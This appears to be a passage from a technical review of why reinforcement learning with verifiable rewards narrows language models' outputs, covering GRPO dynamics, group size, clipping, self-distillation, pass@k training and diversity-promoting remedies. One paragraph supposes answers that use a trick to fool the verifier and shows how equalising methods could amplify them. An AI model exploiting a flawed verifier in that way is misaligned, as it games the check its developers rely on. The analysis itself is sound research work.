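| 97% | 73:1 | 1.3% | 19.4% |
| 99% | 127:1 | 0.8% | 19.8% |

KL hardly registers the difference. At a 97% success rate, the trained policy is 2.94 nats from the reference and the tilted policy 2.77.

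This is only an illustration, because a language model has no separate score for each answer and an update to one answer changes others too. But Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) derive the same tendency for GRPO in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*. In their derivation, the expected change per step in the log odds between two correct answers is proportional to the difference between their probabilities. In a small simulated task with three correct outputs, most of the probability ended up on the output the policy had favoured at the start. GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't prevent this. With very large groups, it changes how fast the probabilities move along the path shown in the table above, but not the path itself.

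A KL penalty opposes this narrowing. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, tested GRPO on a toy problem with two equally rewarded groups of actions. GRPO kept both groups at every penalty weight β above zero. The update rule is therefore more likely to be the cause of narrowing in runs without the penalty.

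The forum post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* attributes the collapse to how training calculates the advantage. Training keeps reinforcing an answer that scores above average, however often it has already rewarded that answer. The post proposes comparing the reward with the value predicted for that particular action, so that reinforcement stops once the prediction is right. Its examples are small tabular problems, much simpler than a language model.

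If the update rule causes the narrowing, the odds in favour of the initially common solution should grow from checkpoint to checkpoint, and repeated runs should favour the same solution.

The illustration doesn't explain a fall in pass@k, because the success rate on its prompt rises throughout, and pass@k rises with it. For pass@k to fall, training must lower the success rate on some prompts, which requires interference between prompts or something else that the exact gradient leaves out.

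### Correct answers that a group misses

In practice, training estimates the gradient from a small group of sampled answers. A correct answer with a probability of 1% is missing from about 85% of groups of 16 (0.99^16). Those groups don't reinforce it, and its probability falls when they make other correct answers more likely.

If the updates were plain averages, they would match the exact gradient over many groups, because the rare answer would get a large boost each time it appeared. But the policy changes before chance differences between groups average out, so an answer that happens to come up less often in early groups becomes less likely to appear in later ones. Lochab and colleagues started a simulated policy with equal probabilities for all its correct answers, and GRPO still concentrated on whichever one happened to come up more often. If sampling chance is the main cause of narrowing,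 runs with different random seeds should keep different solutions.

Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group teaches the model something while missing a given correct answer. If the policy succeeds with probability μ and gives that answer with probability τ, a group of N has mixed results but lacks the answer with probability

(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N.

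For the rare answer in the example above, this risk is 7.6% with groups of 2, 41% with 16, 54% with 40, and 7.6% again with 256. Small groups usually contain no correct answers, so they give GRPO no learning signal, and large groups usually include the rare answer. On a prompt with a 50% success rate, the risk for a 1% answer peaks at 92% with groups of only 7.

Training runs show a similar pattern. Plyusov and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with five group sizes and averaged the results over six mathematics benchmarks:

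| Group size | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.9% | 70.5% |
| 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 36.4% | 71.1% |
| 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| 16 | 38.4% | 67.5% |
| 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% |

Groups of 8, a common choice, reduced pass@256 the most. The formula can't predict which group size will reduce it most, because success rates differ between prompts and change during training. Groups of 2 may also have preserved pass@256 partly because they changed the policy least.

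In another experiment, the model had to find the shortest path through mazes that each had a single accepted answer, so there were no alternative solutions to lose. Pass@k at large k still got worse during training because the model became less able to solve some mazes as it learned others. The three-answer example can't produce this kind of loss between prompts.

### Entropy loss and clipping

In many RLVR runs, the entropy of the next-token distribution drops quickly early in training, and accuracy later stalls. Lochab and colleagues cite an explanation by Cui and colleagues (2025), who found that the tokens a model already favours tend to have positive advantages, so each update strengthens existing preferences. Some of the entropy drop is expected even under the tilted policy.

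Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* that GRPO suppresses uncommon uses of words such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps", which often begin a new line of reasoning. Adding an entropy bonus made their training runs fail sooner, apparently because it also encouraged irrelevant words. But Plyusov and colleagues, using a different model and a tuned coefficient, found that an entropy bonus raised pass@256 on mathematics from 64.1% to 69.5% and pass@1 by half a point. Differences in the size of the bonus and the length of training may explain the disagreement.

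Clipping can also contribute to narrowing. With the usual setting, the training objective stops rewarding increases in a token's probability beyond 1.2 times its value when the answers were sampled. A token at 1% reaches this limit at 1.2%, but a token above 83% can never reach it, so the limit slows the rise of rare tokens but not of the most common ones. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, raises the upper limit. In tests by Plyusov and colleagues with groups of 8, DAPO had a higher pass@256 than GRPO on two Qwen models (69.3% against 64.1%, and 76.1% against 71.1%), but a lower one on a Llama model (54.2% against 59.9%). These figures are weak evidence about clipping because DAPO also makes other changes. Raising the upper limit alone would test the effect directly.

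Huang, Xu and colleagues add a penalty called Lp-Reg to protect useful rare tokens. At each position, it discards tokens with less than 2% of the top token's probability, as presumed noise, and rescales the rest to form a target distribution. If the top token has a probability of 0.9, the filter keeps "wait" at 0.03 and discards "cost" at 0.001. The penalty applies only when a sampled token passed this filter, was among the least likely 0.5 to 1% of tokens in the batch, and belonged to an answer with a negative advantage. The penalty is a forward KL, which becomes large when the policy's probability for a token in the target approaches zero.

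With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, Lp-Reg reached an average single-sample accuracy of 60.17% on five mathematics benchmarks, 2.66 points above the best earlier method tested. A 32-billion-parameter model trained stably for 3,000 steps. The gain in accuracy doesn't show whether the correct answers became more varied.

### Self-distillation

Nicolicioiu and colleagues study a form of self-distillation in which the same model acts as student and teacher. The student writes several answers, and a verifier identifies the correct ones. The teacher then scores each token of the student's answers, with one correct answer in its context as a demonstration. These token scores give much more detailed feedback than a single pass or fail.

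It also changes the target. The ideal policy reweights each answer in the reference by how much a demonstration raises the teacher's probability of that answer, on average. Common solutions gain the most because they supply most of the demonstrations. Suppose the reference gives two correct methods at odds of 4:1, and a demonstration of either method triples the teacher's odds of using it. Four fifths of the demonstrations show the common method, so its odds over the other grow by a factor of 3^(0.8 − 0.2), or 1.9. Without a KL penalty, the target odds are then 7.7:1, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning would have kept them at 4:1.

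On science questions with 16 samples each, the loss was clear:

| Model and training | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, self-distillation | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B, GRPO | 62.0% | 84.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B, self-distillation | 69.1% | 75.5% |

Using three teachers with different demonstrations didn't reduce the narrowing. More varied demonstrations from other models didn't reduce it in a separate path-finding task either. The KL penalty didn't prevent narrowing in the toy problem, where self-distillation settled on one group of actions at every β.

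Token entropy was a misleading measure of output diversity in these runs. On the science questions, the self-distilled models had higher token entropy than the GRPO models, but their extra samples solved fewer new problems. A pass@k curve that flattens after a few samples is a better sign that outputs have narrowed.

### Reducing updates on easy prompts

F-GRPO multiplies every advantage in a group by (1 − the share of samples that passed)^γ, usually with γ = 0.5. At that setting, a group of 8 keeps 94% of its normal weight if one sample passes and 35% if seven pass. The method needs no extra samples. Across three models and three training algorithms, Plyusov and colleagues found that it raised pass@256 on mathematics by 3.9 points on average, and pass@1 never fell.

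They also compared it with other remedies on Qwen2.5-7B, all with groups of 8. One was differential smoothing (Gai and colleagues, 2025), which uses the log-probability of each whole answer.

| Training | Mathematics, pass@1 | Mathematics, pass@256 | Other tasks, pass@1 | Other tasks, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.9% | 70.5% | 9.3% | 70.7% |
| GRPO | 37.3% | 64.1% | 17.1% | 55.9% |
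| Lower learning rate | 37.8% | 69.2% | 16.4% | 57.9% |
| Entropy bonus | 37.8% | 69.5% | 18.7% | 59.9% |
| KL penalty | 37.2% | 72.0% | 19.4% | 60.0% |
| Differential smoothing | 37.7% | 73.8% | 17.9% | 68.3% |
| F-GRPO | 38.6% | 70.3% | 19.2% | 63.3% |

On mathematics, a lower learning rate alone recovered 5.1 of the 6.2 points that F-GRPO gained at k = 256. This makes sense if F-GRPO works mainly by moving the policy less on prompts it already solves. With very large groups, its weight would only change how fast the policy learns on each prompt, and the odds in the three-answer example would follow the same path as without the weight. On other tasks, the lower learning rate recovered only 2.0 of 7.4 points, so the reweighting seems to have a further effect there.

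The KL penalty also did well, as the theory would suggest. It raised pass@256 on mathematics above the base model's, but it lowered pass@1 by 0.1 points and required extra computation to run the reference model. A team that has dropped the penalty and finds its model's outputs narrowing could reasonably start by restoring it. On other tasks, no remedy matched the base model's pass@256.

### Training for the best of several answers

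Developers sometimes train a model and then also use best-of-n when it answers. *The Best of N Worlds* shows that the training can make best-of-n less effective. GRPO on programming problems, with a reward equal to the share of tests passed, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 on CodeContests from 21.1% to 25.7% but lowered its pass@128 from 54.1% to 51.6%. A user who drew 128 programs and kept one that passed would have done slightly better with the model from before GRPO. With an all-or-nothing reward, training failed and pass@1 dropped to 9.2%.

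Training on pass@k can protect coverage across problems without protecting the variety of answers to each one. For a prompt with success rate p, the gradient of pass@k is the ordinary gradient multiplied by k(1 − p)^(k−1). With k = 8, this factor is 5.6 at a success rate of 5% and 0.06 at 50%, so problems that eight attempts would probably solve anyway have little effect on training. But the factor is the same for every correct answer to a prompt. In the three-answer example, the exact pass@k gradient would widen the odds along the same path as the ordinary gradient, only more slowly near the end.

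Max@k extends the idea to graded rewards by maximizing the expected highest reward among k answers, so an answer earns credit only for beating the best of the others. *The Best of N Worlds* adapts this to training that reuses answers from slightly older versions of the policy. After one pass through the data, the method reached an average best score of 0.718 with 128 attempts on CodeContests, compared with 0.701 for ordinary training with the same number of updates per batch. With one attempt, it scored lower than ordinary training (0.370 against 0.401). The differences were smaller on LiveCodeBench (0.616 against 0.608 with 128 attempts, and 0.338 against 0.343 with one). Four passes of ordinary training scored higher than both there, at 0.627 with 128 attempts and 0.347 with one, so the new objective isn't always the best use of more computation.

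Max@k gradients are also noisy. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the noise to estimators that never give an answer negative credit. If one answer in a group of 8 passes, such an estimator gives it a credit of 1 and the failures 0. The paper's method, MaxPO, subtracts from each answer's credit a baseline calculated without that answer, so the success keeps its 1 and each failure gets −0.14. The credits add up to zero in every group, and the expected gradient is unchanged. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, MaxPO cut gradient variance by 77% relative to PKPO, an earlier pass@k method. The paper reports pass@256 gains over PKPO of 2.4% on that model and 5.2% on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The group must be larger than k, so training for a large k takes a lot of compute.

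### Changing the odds among correct answers

Other methods go beyond preserving the reference policy's odds among correct answers and try to make those answers equally likely. Lochab and colleagues add a penalty for uneven probabilities among correct answers, which shifts credit from common ones to rare ones without changing the total credit. With models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, they report gains of up to 10 points in pass@64 on AIME 2024 and up to 45% more variety in the equations that correct solutions use, with competitive pass@1.

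GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward instead. Their method, MARA, picks a good answer that the reference policy gives often and adds a bonus to the rarer good ones. Two correct answers become equally likely when the bonus for the rarer one is β times the log of their odds under the reference policy, which is 0.14 for odds of 4:1 and β = 0.1. They report more variety with no loss of quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

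*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each reward by the answer's current probability. This works only if the update treats that divisor as a constant. Otherwise the objective would be the average of reward/p over answers drawn from p, which equals the sum of all rewards and doesn't depend on the policy. With the divisor fixed, each step raises the sum of reward × ln p, which is largest when probabilities are proportional to rewards. If a KL penalty is added, its coefficient β then only sets how close the result stays to the reference.

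Giving every correct solution equal probability is risky when the verifier is flawed. Suppose 2% of accepted answers use a trick that fools the verifier, and the rest use a single valid solution. Tilting keeps the trick at 2%, but a method that counted it as a second correct solution would raise it to 50%. LAD avoids this increase. According to Lochab and colleagues, it replaces the usual objective with one that preserves the previous policy's proportions among correct answers, so it corrects the update rule without favouring rare answers.

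Replacing the penalty's KL with the forward KL does not bring the same benefit, even though forward KL punishes a policy for dropping answers. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) gives the resulting optimum, in which each answer's probability is β times its reference probability divided by (Z − reward), for a constant Z larger than any reward. Answers with equal rewards therefore keep their reference odds, as they do under the usual penalty. The main difference is that failures keep more probability. With a 5% starting success rate and β = 0.1, the forward penalty's target succeeds 90.5% of the time, and the usual penalty's target 99.9%. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that the usual direction worked better for mathematics on a small Qwen model, and suggests that the forward version keeps entropy higher than is useful.

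When developers know what distribution they want, they can reward the policy for matching it. *MaD-RL* (2026) does this by counting how often each answer appears among the samples. Some smoothing is necessary because KL becomes infinite when one distribution gives zero probability to an answer that the other allows. The method has a narrow range of uses because nobody knows the right distribution for most open-ended questions.

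### Writing several answers in one response

In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reason about several possibilities and list distinct answers in a single response. The reward was the number of correct answers in the list. They compared the answers listed by an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way with the same number of separate samples from a model trained by ordinary RLVR.

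On a medical dataset where several diagnoses can fit the same symptoms, the average number of correct diagnoses per set of three rose from 0.62 to 0.79, and the number of tokens fell from 1,191 to 677. First-answer accuracy fell from 50% to 42%, but asking the ordinary RLVR model for three diagnoses also lowered it to 42%, so the loss seems to come from the format rather than the training.

On programming problems from the MBPP benchmark, first-answer accuracy rose from 29% to 49%, while token use fell by more than half. The gain is smaller compared with the untrained model when asked for several programs, which already scored 34%. On questions with missing context, first-answer accuracy stayed at 19%, but the average number of correct answers per set rose from 0.17 to 0.27.

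This approach moves some of best-of-n's search into a single response, but something still has to choose from the list. A programmer can run the tests on each program. A doctor may want to see all three diagnoses, in which case a lower score on the first one could be acceptable.
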